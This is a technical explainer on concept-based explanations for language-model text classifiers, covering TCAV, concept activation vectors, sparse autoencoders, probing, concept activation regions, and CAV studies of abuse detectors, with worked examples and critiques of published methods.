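# Concept-Based Explanations for Language Models: Hand-Defined Concepts, Learned Concepts and Editing in Concept Space

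## What a concept-based explanation says about a text classifier

A text classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news article. A concept-based explanation accounts for the classifier's predictions using ideas that people recognise, such as "positive adjectives" or "politics". It draws on the classifier's internal activity, which consists of long lists of unnamed numbers. Methods differ mostly in how they get from these numbers to a named idea.

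The approach began with image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how much a classifier's "zebra" prediction depends on stripes. The classifier had no "striped" label, so they supplied example pictures of striped things, found what distinguished those pictures inside the network, and measured how sensitive the zebra score was to that difference. The method did not require changing the classifier.

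Little in that method is specific to images, since a language model also turns its input into vectors. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a text example from the software library Captum, whose sentiment classifier comes with two concepts, Positive Adjectives and Neutral. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that concept bottleneck models, a related family, force the computation through concepts that a person specified in advance, whereas Kim's method explains a classifier that has already been trained.

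### From a film review to a label score

A classifier built on BERT, the language model Google released in 2018, might be given the review "A warm, funny and quietly moving film." The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of rarer words. This review has nine tokens (seven words, a comma and a full stop). The software then adds a special classification token (CLS) at the front and a separator at the end, and converts each of the eleven tokens into a vector of 768 numbers.

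Twelve layers then transform these vectors one after another. (The version in *EmotionX-HSU* (2019), a typical emotion classifier of the period, has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.) Within each layer, the attention mechanism mixes information from all the tokens into each token's vector, giving more weight to the tokens most relevant to it. After a few layers, the vector for "moving" reflects the words around it, so it would be different in "a moving van". Such a vector is called a contextual embedding. More generally, any vector that a layer computes is called an activation.

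For the label, only one vector counts. The CLS token has no meaning of its own, and training turns its final vector into a summary of the whole text, the CLS embedding. A small last component, the classification head, computes a score for each label:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the CLS embedding, w holds 768 weights for the label, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. If "positive" scores 2 and "negative" scores −1, a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities of about 95% and 5%.

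According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the CLS embedding, which summarizes the text, discards useful contextual information held in other tokens and intermediate layers. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) explores ways to enrich the embedding with vectors from those tokens and layers. An explanation computed from the CLS embedding alone can thus miss concepts that exist elsewhere in the network.

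### Neurons, directions and gradients

Broadly, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as an intermediate coordinate inside a layer's feed-forward block that "fires" when its value is positive. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so we can't count on finding one neuron for praise and another for boredom. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has coordinates, though Barez and colleagues class this as a hypothesis that nobody has established for large language models.

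Researchers therefore also look at directions. Moving along a direction changes many coordinates at once in fixed proportions. Suppose a layer had two neurons instead of 768, the review's activation were h = (2, 1), and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) corresponded to praise. The projection h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 would then measure how much praise the activation contains.

The direction usually comes from a linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate of an activation vector by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Someone collects texts with praise and texts without it, runs both sets through the network, and trains the classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weights form the concept activation vector (CAV), which is at right angles to the dividing boundary.

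The gradient connects the direction to the label by giving, for each coordinate, how fast the label score rises as that coordinate increases slightly. Suppose the positive score in the two-neuron layer is 3 times the first coordinate minus the second. The gradient is then (3, −1), and a step along v changes the score at a rate of 3 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 1, so more praise raises the score. In a real network, several layers may lie between the activation and the score, so the gradient differs from text to text. The TCAV score, introduced by Kim and colleagues, is the share of inputs for which the rate along v is positive.

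All this assumes that a straight line in activation space can represent a concept. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list a fair number of counterexamples.

### Why a list of important words may miss the idea

Input attribution, the older and more common kind of explanation, gives each word of the text an importance weight. For the review above, it might pick out "funny", "moving" and "warm". This list would fit a classifier that recognises praise, which is what a reader will conclude, but it would also fit one that favours comedies, or one that reacts to any emotional vocabulary and would treat "harrowing" the same way. All three classifiers would agree on this review. Telling them apart requires a unit of explanation that covers many words at once and can be tested on texts containing none of the original three.

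Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that is identifiable across contexts, and give "words of praise" as one example. "Superb", "gripping" and "a delight from start to finish" share no words, yet they can all shift an activation in the same direction. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, argue from psychology that people reason with groups of similar examples, so importance weights for single input features are at the wrong level of abstraction.

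The best-known evidence comes from images. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to rely on the object, the caption or both, and its accuracy on pictures without captions showed which. Fifty online workers then looked at saliency maps, which highlight the important pixels, and rated how much the object and the caption mattered to the network. They correctly judged which mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. TCAV scores tracked the correct answer closely. The comparison is a little uneven because the paper reports a human trial only for saliency maps and checks TCAV directly against the measured accuracies. The experiment also used images, and a highlighted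 word tells a reader more than a highlighted pixel does. The same difficulty still applies to text, because a reader who knows which words a model relied on may not know what the model took them as evidence of.

Attribution has other problems. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some produce nearly the same explanation even when the model's parameters change.

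### Two meanings of "learned concept"

The phrase "learned concept" is used in two senses. It can mean something the model acquired in training, such as a distinction between praise and complaint, which is present whether or not anyone looks for it. It can also mean a direction, cluster or group of neurons that an explanation method extracts from the activations and a person then interprets. The extracted pattern is evidence of what the model acquired, but it can be poor evidence.

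A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. It is trained to reconstruct the activation accurately while keeping most features switched off for any one token.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 6,144 features on a BERT classifier of news topics, allowing eight features to be active per token. One feature responds to sports statistics and is associated with correct "Sports" predictions. They describe each feature as a concept that the model has learned, which is the first meaning of "learned concept". But when five doctoral students tried the tool, some found features that they could not interpret or whose behaviour they could not reproduce, and the researchers suggested experimenting with the SAE's size and sparsity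 as a remedy. Changing these settings of the explanation method can change the list of features without changing the classifier, so the list is not simply an inventory of what the classifier learned. It is safer to use "learned concept" only for the method's output, and to refer to what the model learned in training when that is what is meant.

With a hand-defined concept, a person first chooses the idea and specifies it through example texts, a word list or a rule. An algorithm may still fit a CAV to the activations, but the person has already chosen the name and the examples. This makes the result easy to read, but as Feldhus and Kopf point out, a fixed set of concepts can miss representations that the model has learned. For example, someone who tests only "positive adjectives" will not find out that the classifier also relies on the names of famous directors.

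Learned concepts can reveal such surprises, but someone has to interpret them afterward and may get them wrong. Yang and colleagues contrast Captum's manually defined concepts with two examples of learned ones. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas found neurons that had learned shallow word-based shortcuts, and Variational Language Concepts (VALC) is a probabilistic model that learns concepts without concept labels.

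### Encoded, used or sufficient

An explanation can make a weak or a strong claim about a concept, however the concept was found. The weakest claim is that the classifier's activations encode the concept. For example, a sentiment classifier's activations for "The plot dragged" may well encode the verb's past tense, even though changing the sentence to "The plot drags" leaves the label negative. The standard test of this claim is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the activations.

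A probe can recover a property that the model doesn't use, so a successful probe doesn't show that the property affects the model's output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes reliably recovered a linguistic property even from models that could not use it for their task. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates why with a small network that adds three numbers. One neuron holds the sum of the first two numbers, a second holds the sum of all three, and a third holds the last number. The output copies only the second neuron. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the neurons hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the 5 perfectly from the first neuron, but replacing it with 100 leaves the output at 9.

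The next claim is that the prediction depends on the concept. For "A warm, funny and quietly moving film", this means that the positive score would drop if praise were removed from the activation. In the two-neuron example, removing the concept means subtracting 2v, the projection of h onto v, from h. This changes the activation from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the score from 5 to 3. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) turned this kind of removal into a general test and found that high probe accuracy for a property does not mean that the model uses that property for its main task.

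Sentiment itself passes the test in larger models. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that removing a single direction eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy on sentences from film reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from the activations at commas, which summarized the sentiment of the preceding words, a role that a word list would be unlikely to reveal.

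In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotion lowered sentiment accuracy by 5 to 37 percentage points in three language models, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. This accuracy was measured with an extra linear classifier attached to the altered layer, so the drop shows how much that classifier depends on the direction and is weaker evidence of how the model itself would answer. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) scored the models' own choice between candidate words. Removing a whole set of emotion directions lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.33 points in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 9.67 points in one with 3 billion, while a random removal of the same rank lowered it by less than one point.

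The same paper separates dependence from sensitivity. Adding an emotion direction to an activation shifts the output, but this does not show that the model normally relies on that direction. In the two-neuron layer, an activation of (0.8, −0.6) contains no praise, so removing praise changes nothing, yet adding praise would still raise the score at a rate of 1. Gradients measure sensitivity, while removal comes closer to measuring faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Removal can still understate the model's reliance on a concept because, as Barez and colleagues note, an unchanged output may only mean that a redundant copy of the information took over.

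The strongest claim is that the concept is sufficient for the label in any context. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) study abuse detectors, for which words of negative emotion are a reasonable signal. Their example of a harmless sentence is "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed." A detector that labels this sentence abusive because "oppressed" is a negative word, and treats every sentence with such a word the same way, has learned what they call a false global sufficiency. They distinguish this from an ordinary spurious correlation, in which the feature is irrelevant to the label, because negative emotion is relevant to abuse but not sufficient for it.

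Yeh and colleagues use "sufficient" in another sense, calling a set of concepts sufficient if the model's predictions can be reconstructed from the whole set. Their completeness score is the accuracy attainable from the concepts alone divided by the model's own accuracy, after subtracting chance accuracy from both. If chance is 50%, the model reaches 90% and the concepts allow 80%, the score is 30/40, or 0.75. A high score does not mean that any single concept determines the label. In one of their examples, the model outputs whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no features are "yes". All the features together give a score of 1, and leaving out one lowers it to 0.

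## Testing a concept defined by hand

Testing with CAVs (TCAV), the method of Kim and colleagues, can check whether a film-review classifier responds to praise. Because it works with gradients, it tests the classifier's sensitivity to praise but doesn't show whether the classifier relied on praise to reach its labels.

### The procedure

The test starts from a trained classifier, a concept, and a set of texts that carry the label under study, here positive reviews.

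1. Collect texts that show the concept, such as sentences of praise. They need not come from the classifier's training data.
2. Collect comparison texts, usually a random sample of ordinary text.
3. Choose a layer, run both sets through the classifier, and record the layer's activation for each text.
4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations.
5. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept texts, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV, v.
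6. For each positive review x, compute the gradient of the positive score at the chosen layer and take its dot product with v. The result, S(x), is the directional derivative.
7. Count the share of reviews for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 with fresh comparison texts (Kim and colleagues typically do so 500 times) and run a t-test on the scores.

Let a(x) be the activation of text x at the chosen layer, and let g be the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a score for the label. Then

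S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [g(a(x) + εv) − g(a(x))] / ε = ∇g(a(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of texts with S(x) > 0) / (number of texts)

where both counts cover only texts with the label under study. Take a layer with two neurons, a CAV of v = (0.8, 0.6) and five positive reviews:

| Review | Gradient | S(x) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 | yes |
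| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5 | no |
| 4 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.1 | yes |
| 5 | (0, 1) | 0.6 | yes |

The TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. This does not mean that praise accounts for 80% of the prediction. Only the signs count, so review 4, where praise barely matters, weighs as much as review 1, where its effect is eight times as large. Kim and colleagues point out that one could use the sizes too. The documentation of the Captum library describes one such measure, the sum of the positive rates divided by the sum of all the rates with their signs removed. For the five reviews that is 1.7/2.2, or 0.77. (The library's code returns the plain average instead, which is 0.24.)

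The repetition in step 8 is necessary because the procedure always produces a vector. Even two random sets of text differ in some way, so a linear classifier will find a meaningless boundary between them. Kim and colleagues therefore test whether the mean score across runs differs from 0.5, and halve the usual significance threshold to correct for multiple testing. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) replace 0.5 with a measured baseline. They train extra CAVs to separate one random set from another, and accept a concept only if its scores differ from those of the random CAVs at p < 0.01. This baseline is often very close to 0.5.

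Passing such a test doesn't guarantee a large effect. With 500 runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 would pass easily.

### Choosing the texts, the separator and the layer

Concept sets are usually small, because somebody has to write or pick the examples. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept in some experiments, and Nicolson and colleagues used 70 in a study of skin lesions. In a layer with 768 coordinates, a flat boundary can separate up to 769 points however they are labelled, barring special alignments. A linear classifier that perfectly separates 60 training texts is therefore no evidence that the layer encodes praise. The better test is its accuracy on texts that weren't used to fit it. Captum sets aside a third of the texts for this by default, and Nicolson and colleagues focused on CAVs with at least 90% accuracy on unseen examples.

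A linear classifier is not the only way to get a direction. The simplest alternative is the mean difference:

v = mean activation of the concept texts − mean activation of the comparison texts

The mean difference and a linear classifier can give different directions. Suppose the first neuron's value is praise plus text length, the second neuron's value is text length alone, and the texts with and without praise have the same mix of lengths. The mean difference points along (1, 0). A linear classifier will do better with (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron's value cancels the length and leaves only praise. But (1, −1) is a worse direction to move in, because a step along it also lowers the second neuron's value, as if the text had become shorter.

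In practice the difference between methods may be small. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that several methods produced very similar CAVs. They prefer the mean difference because it gives a steadier vector for the same computing time. They also cite other researchers' figure that it is about 46 times faster than logistic regression, a common linear classifier.

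The direction found for a concept depends as much on the comparison texts as on the concept texts. If the concept texts praise films and the comparison texts are random news sentences, the direction may represent opinion in general, or just talk about films. It is more likely to represent approval if the comparison texts are complaints about films. Kim and colleagues call a vector trained to separate two concepts a relative CAV, and suggest using it for related concepts such as brown hair and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs overlap.

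In the skin-lesion study by Nicolson and colleagues, linear classifiers for medical features reached only 50–65% accuracy on unseen images when the comparison images were random. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the comparison images were labelled as lacking the feature, but features with opposite meanings then often had the most similar CAVs. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels resembled the one for irregular blood vessels more than any other. The researchers suspect that this happened because the two features shared a comparison set, and the pattern was absent with random images. Many of the TCAV scores looked medically sensible with either comparison set, but the researchers concluded that neither set could produce meaningful scores for these features.

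As for the layer, the accuracy of the linear classifiers tends to rise towards the output, and Nicolson and colleagues work mostly with late layers for that reason. It is possible to go too far. Suppose that everything after the chosen layer is linear, so that the label score is

g(a) = u · a + c

for some fixed weights u and a constant c. The gradient is then u for every text. S(x) = u · v is therefore the same number for every text, and the TCAV score is 1 if that number is positive and 0 otherwise. The BERT classifier described earlier computes its score as w · h + b from the CLS embedding h, so a TCAV test on that embedding can only return 0 or 1, even for a random vector. With two labels, using the probability instead of the score does not help, because the gradient then varies in length from text to text but keeps its direction.

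Nicolson and colleagues skip any layer that has no non-linear step after it, because the gradients there are the same for all texts. In the layers just below, the gradients may still be nearly the same for all texts. A score of 0.95 is weak evidence for a concept if random CAVs in the same layer also score close to 0 or 1.

### A sentiment example and its flaws

A tutorial for Captum applies the method to a small convolutional network that classifies IMDB film reviews. The network represents each word by the same vector of 50 numbers in every context. It slides 100 filters over windows of three neighbouring words, another 100 over windows of four, and another 100 over windows of five. It then keeps each filter's strongest response and combines the 300 responses into a single output. Every text has exactly seven tokens, with the word "pad" filling the end of short ones.

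The tutorial compares the concept Positive Adjectives with five sets of texts called Neutral. It reports that Positive Adjectives scores consistently high on positive sentences and low on negative ones, and that the difference from Neutral on the positive sentences is statistically significant. The tutorial describes its concepts as curated for demonstration, so it need not meet the standards of a study. But people learn the method from examples like this one, and several things about it would mislead them.

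The most serious flaw is the layout of the texts. Each praise example is one or two words in a row of full stops. The neutral examples are fragments of poetry, such as "when i peruse the conquered fame of", and none of the ten that the tutorial prints contains a full stop. A linear classifier could therefore separate the sets perfectly by detecting full stops and ignoring the adjectives, and the CAV would then represent the layout rather than praise. The accuracy check would not reveal this, because the held-out texts have the same layout.

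The full stops keep the context free of other content, and the tutorial also moves the adjectives around within the row so that the concept does not depend on position. The comparison texts needed to be built the same way, with neutral adjectives such as "wooden" or "weekly" in identical rows of full stops. The main difference between the sets would then have been the kind of adjective.

The word lists are also odd. "Love it" and "like it" are not adjectives, and "antic", "fantastical" and "grotesque" are not praise. Those last three, together with "fantastic", look like a thesaurus entry for "fantastic" in its older sense of "bizarre". The supposedly neutral poetry includes "peaceful" and "worthless".

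Each score rests on three sentences, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The five comparison sets change the CAV but not these three sentences, so the significance test doesn't measure how the classifier treats other reviews. The tutorial also presents agreement between two layers as a sign of consistency. These layers are the four-word and five-word filters, which work in parallel on the same input, so their agreement is weak evidence of what happens at different depths of a network.

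The results for the three negative sentences are also puzzling. The network has only one output, and the code takes its gradient for both groups of sentences, so one would expect a direction for praise to push the output the same way in both, whichever sentiment a high output stands for. Instead, the tutorial reports high scores for the positive sentences and treats the low scores for the negative ones as confirmation. A non-linear network can behave like this, but the result fits just as well with a CAV that does not represent praise.

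The significance test also has a flaw, which Captum's source code confirms. When an experiment compares two concepts, the linear classifier has a single weight vector w, and Captum assigns −w to one concept and w to the other. It then counts how often each vector has a positive dot product with the gradient. The two products always have opposite signs unless they are zero, so the two scores add up to 1 if no product is exactly zero, as with the 0.58 and 0.42 in the documentation. In the five-review example above, the comparison concept would automatically receive 0.2.

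The Neutral scores therefore add no information to the Positive Adjectives scores. Yet the tutorial runs a two-sample t-test between the five scores for Positive Adjectives and the five for Neutral, as though it had ten independent measurements. Suppose the scores for Positive Adjectives were 1, 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The Neutral scores would then be 0, 0, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and the test would give p = 0.013, below the tutorial's threshold of 0.05. Testing only the five Positive Adjectives scores against 0.5, as Kim and colleagues do, would give p = 0.09. Including the Neutral scores multiplies the t-statistic by √2 and doubles the degrees of freedom from four to eight.

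### Concepts that do not lie in one direction

Using a CAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate activations with the concept from activations without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, because the network was not trained to separate the concept. For example, a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows needs boundaries between the four animals, but not between striped and plain ones. If tigers and zebras sit at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, a straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. Something similar could happen in text if praise for the acting and praise for the plot formed two clusters with complaints in between.

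Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They use a kernel, a function of two activations that is large when the two are close together, and define the concept density at an activation h as

density(h) = average closeness to the concept examples − average closeness to the comparison examples

"Concept Activation Regions" treats a concept as present wherever in a model's activation space examples of the concept are denser than examples without it, as measured with a kernel. In practice, a support vector classifier with the same kernel draws a curved boundary around this area, the concept activation region. The paper's counterpart to the TCAV score, the TCAR score, is the share of a label's inputs whose activations fall inside the region.

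They tried this on text in what they call a toy experiment, training a small convolutional network on IMDB reviews and then collecting 90 sentences with positive adjectives and 90 lines of poetry without any. A region fitted to the network's second-to-last layer classified 87% of 60 further sentences correctly. This is decent evidence that the layer distinguishes the two sets. The researchers did not fit a linear CAV for comparison, so the result does not show that text needs regions. As in the tutorial, the contrast with poetry is also a problem, because the region may partly separate verse from prose.

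The stronger evidence for regions comes from other kinds of data. On handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the true share of a label's examples that show the concept. The correlations were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for TCAR, and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

This comparison favours TCAR by design. A TCAR score measures how often the concept is present in the activations, as the yardstick does, whereas a TCAV score measures whether more of the concept would raise the label score. A concept can be present in every example of a class without affecting the label score, so a TCAV score that differs from the yardstick is not necessarily wrong. The comparison also uses the second-to-last layer, which in the bird network is followed by only one linear layer. TCAV works badly there, for the reasons given above.

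A sensitivity test can also use regions. At any activation, the gradient of the concept density points towards more of the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar show that this gradient can replace v in the formula for S(x), which gives the concept a different direction for each text.

### How much the comparison texts move the result

Because the comparison texts are a random sample, a second run of the test gives a different CAV and often a different score. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a case where one run gives a score of 0.7 and the next gives 0.5, so the concept seems to matter in the first run but not in the second. In the first theoretical analysis of this variation, they hold the concept texts fixed and let the number of comparison texts, N, grow. Assuming that the CAV converges to a limit as N grows, they prove that its variance around that limit falls in proportion to 1/N. The variance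 of S(x) falls at the same rate, since S(x) is a dot product with the CAV.

The TCAV score behaves differently because it uses only the sign of S(x). Imagine 100 positive reviews, of which 50 have a clearly positive S(x), 30 a clearly negative one, and 20 a value very close to zero. If those 20 have similar gradients, a tiny change in the CAV can flip them all together, and the score jumps between 0.5 and 0.7. More comparison texts make the changes in the CAV smaller. But a review whose S(x) varies around exactly zero will still come out positive about half the time. (If S(x) is only close to zero, its sign does settle eventually, though this may take a very large sample.)

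Their text experiments used a BERT sentiment classifier for IMDB reviews, with hand-picked sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives that extend the Captum examples. They varied N from 10 to 300, drew the comparison texts from a pool of 50,000, and computed 50 CAVs for each N. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. They also tested SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, and report the same general pattern.

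For BERT they summarise the measured variances with curves of the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that would remain with unlimited comparison texts. These curves make it possible to calculate how far a single TCAV score typically strays from its average:

| Method and BERT layer | Standard deviation at N = 10 | Standard deviation at N = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, layer 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
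| Logistic regression, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Mean difference, layer 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Mean difference, layer 4 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Even with 300 comparison texts, logistic regression gives quite noisy scores. A single score of 0.65 in layer 4 would be only one standard deviation from 0.5. Using the mean difference instead removes most of this noise. This result is more hopeful than Wenkmann and Garreau's general conclusion that in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stays about the same as N grows.

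It also suggests that reviews with S(x) near zero are only part of the explanation for BERT, since both methods used the same classifier. The variance of the CAVs from logistic regression was also not yet falling at the 1/N rate. In layer 2, going from 10 to 300 comparison texts cut it by a factor of about 4, compared with 30 under the 1/N rule. The mean-difference vectors followed the rule almost exactly. These results don't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as N becomes very large, but for logistic regression on BERT, "roughly 1/N" overstates how fast the variance falls over the range of N that people actually use.

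When Wenkmann and Garreau used more concept texts for BERT, the CAVs became more stable. They warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

Their practical advice depends on what the CAV is for:

- **For a TCAV score,** divide the available comparison texts among several runs of modest size and average the scores. The variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. Doubling the number of runs took about 1.5 times as long in their experiments.
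- **For the vector itself,** for example to edit activations, use the mean difference and put as many comparison texts as possible into one run. Doubling their number halves the variance.

They add that the right numbers have to be worked out separately for each model and layer. Averaging five runs, as in the tutorial, would reduce a standard deviation of 0.15 to about 0.07, so a difference of 0.1 between two concepts could still easily be noise.

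### Errors that averaging does not remove

A perfectly stable score can still be wrong, and Wenkmann and Garreau state that they study only stability. The best evidence on other errors comes from image classifiers, mainly from work by Nicolson and colleagues. They generated pictures of coloured and textured shapes so that they knew which features decided each label, and they also tested a standard photo classifier.

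The choice of layer can cause errors. In the network for artificial shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on one label when measured in one layer and a negative influence when measured in the next, even though linear classifiers detected the shapes with over 93% accuracy in both layers. Such direct contradictions were uncommon. But for 23% of the combinations of concept and label in the artificial pictures, and 14% in the photographs, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite direction of influence from the rest.

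Nicolson and colleagues also prove that two CAVs from different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step along the first CAV. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition, so tests in different layers examine somewhat different versions of a concept. The researchers recommend testing several layers, but there is no general rule for deciding which result to trust if the results differ.

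The choice of examples can also change a CAV. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CAVs for the same concept can point in quite different directions when they come from different collections of examples. "Praise" from film reviews and "praise" from restaurant reviews may therefore be different vectors, and it would be sensible to compute both before drawing conclusions about praise in general. The concept's position within the examples can matter too. Nicolson and colleagues were able to create CAVs for stripes on the left or right of an image, and they found preliminary signs of the same effect in transformers, the type of network that includes BERT. If all the concept texts open with the word of praise, the CAV may represent praise at the start of a sentence.

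The hardest error to notice comes from concepts that occur together. In one version of the artificial pictures, only triangles could be red. The trained network identified striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them, so it probably did not need colour. Yet "red" received a high TCAV score for that label. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become similar, so moving towards red also meant moving partly towards triangles. Film reviews could easily produce the same error. If enthusiastic reviewers often mention awards, a CAV for awards could get a high score because of the praise that usually accompanies them.

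Concepts that exclude each other cause a related problem. The CAVs for red, blue and green often pointed away from one another, so the vector for red also meant "not blue" and "not green". A CAV for praise might likewise also mean "no complaint", and a high score would then not show whether the classifier responds to praise or to the absence of complaint. Nicolson and colleagues suggest measuring the similarity between the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any scores. For praise, the obvious concepts to compare are complaint, emotional language in general and anything else that distinguishes the concept texts from the comparison texts.

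## What hand-defined concepts showed about abuse detectors

Isar Nejadgholi and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada made the fullest use of concept vectors on text classifiers, in three studies from 2022 and 2023 on abuse detectors. In all three, the detectors use RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, and the CAVs are computed from the CLS embedding, just below the classification head. TCAV scores computed from this embedding tend towards 0 or 1, which affects how to read the results.

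### Abuse that takes background knowledge to recognise

The first study is about detectors applied to a new kind of abuse after their training. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) trained detectors on two general collections from before COVID-19, Wiki (Wikipedia comments) and Founta (tweets). They tested the detectors on two collections of pandemic tweets, EA and CH, which contain abuse of Asian people.

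The researchers labelled an abusive tweet explicit if a reader who knew nothing about the pandemic could recognise the abuse from its profanity, insults or rudeness. A tweet insisting that the disease is really "wuhanvirus" counted as implicit. In CH, 85% of the abusive tweets were explicit, compared with 8% in the part of EA that they checked.

They then defined each concept with 100 hand-picked tweets. For every concept they computed 1,000 CAVs, each from five of the 100 tweets, and measured the TCAV scores on 2,000 random tweets. AUC in the table is the chance that a detector scores a random abusive tweet above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

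| Training data | AUC on EA (mostly implicit) | AUC on CH (mostly explicit) | TCAV, explicit abuse | TCAV, implicit abuse from EA | TCAV, implicit abuse from CH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Founta | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| EA | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| CH | 0.86 | – | – | 0.35 | – |

At its normal threshold, the Wiki detector caught 78% of the abusive tweets in CH but only 21% of those in EA. This fits the TCAV scores, which suggest that the two general detectors respond to explicit abuse of Asian people, even though they were not trained on any abuse about the pandemic, but barely respond to implicit abuse.

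The collections differ in more than explicitness. The CH detector was trained on only 2,319 tweets, with mostly explicit abuse, yet it reached 0.86 on EA, probably helped by shared vocabulary. Of the 100 most frequent words in each collection's abusive texts, EA and CH share 50, a third of them about the pandemic, while EA and Wiki share 15, none of them hateful. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) has a cleaner design, in which GPT-4 rewrote explicit hate tweets as implicit ones with the same target and meaning. After a manual check, 375 of the 1,000 rewrites remained as a test set for detectors trained only on explicit hate.

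The CH detector also fits the TCAV explanation poorly. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that it is not sensitive to implicit abuse because its score of 0.35 does not differ significantly from the score for random tweets, and they conclude the same about the Wiki detector, which scores 0.32. The reported figures make these conclusions doubtful. The 0.32 has a standard deviation of 0.44 over 1,000 vectors, so an ordinary t-test would put it more than 20 standard errors above zero. That test would exaggerate the evidence because all the vectors reuse the same 100 tweets, but the scores are not clearly zero.

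### Why they averaged, and what a zero then means

Nejadgholi and colleagues first tried fitting a linear classifier, as in the original method, but the results varied so much with the choice of random texts that they were not reproducible. This is consistent with the noise that Wenkmann and Garreau later measured for logistic regression. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same weakness with an attack that manipulates the vector to push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1.

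Nejadgholi's group therefore left out the random texts and used the plain average of the concept texts' embeddings as the CAV. This is steadier, but unlike the mean difference described earlier, it subtracts nothing, so the vector also contains whatever all tweets have in common.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates. The first is 4 for every tweet, and the second averages 0 for random tweets, 1 for implicit abuse and 3 for explicit abuse. If the gradient of the abuse score is (−1, 2), the rates of change along the three plain averages are:

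- random tweets: −4 + 0 = −4, so the TCAV score is 0
- implicit abuse: −4 + 2 = −2, so the TCAV score is 0
- explicit abuse: −4 + 6 = 2, so the TCAV score is 1

The mean difference for implicit abuse would be (0, 1), with a rate of 2 and a TCAV score of 1. The detector does respond to implicit abuse in this example, but the shared part of the embedding hides it.

Something like this seems to have happened in the published scores. Sets of random tweets scored 0.00 for every detector, whereas meaningless directions should average about 0.5. A zero in the table therefore means that the average vector lowers the abuse score or leaves it unchanged, which isn't enough to show that the detector ignores the concept.

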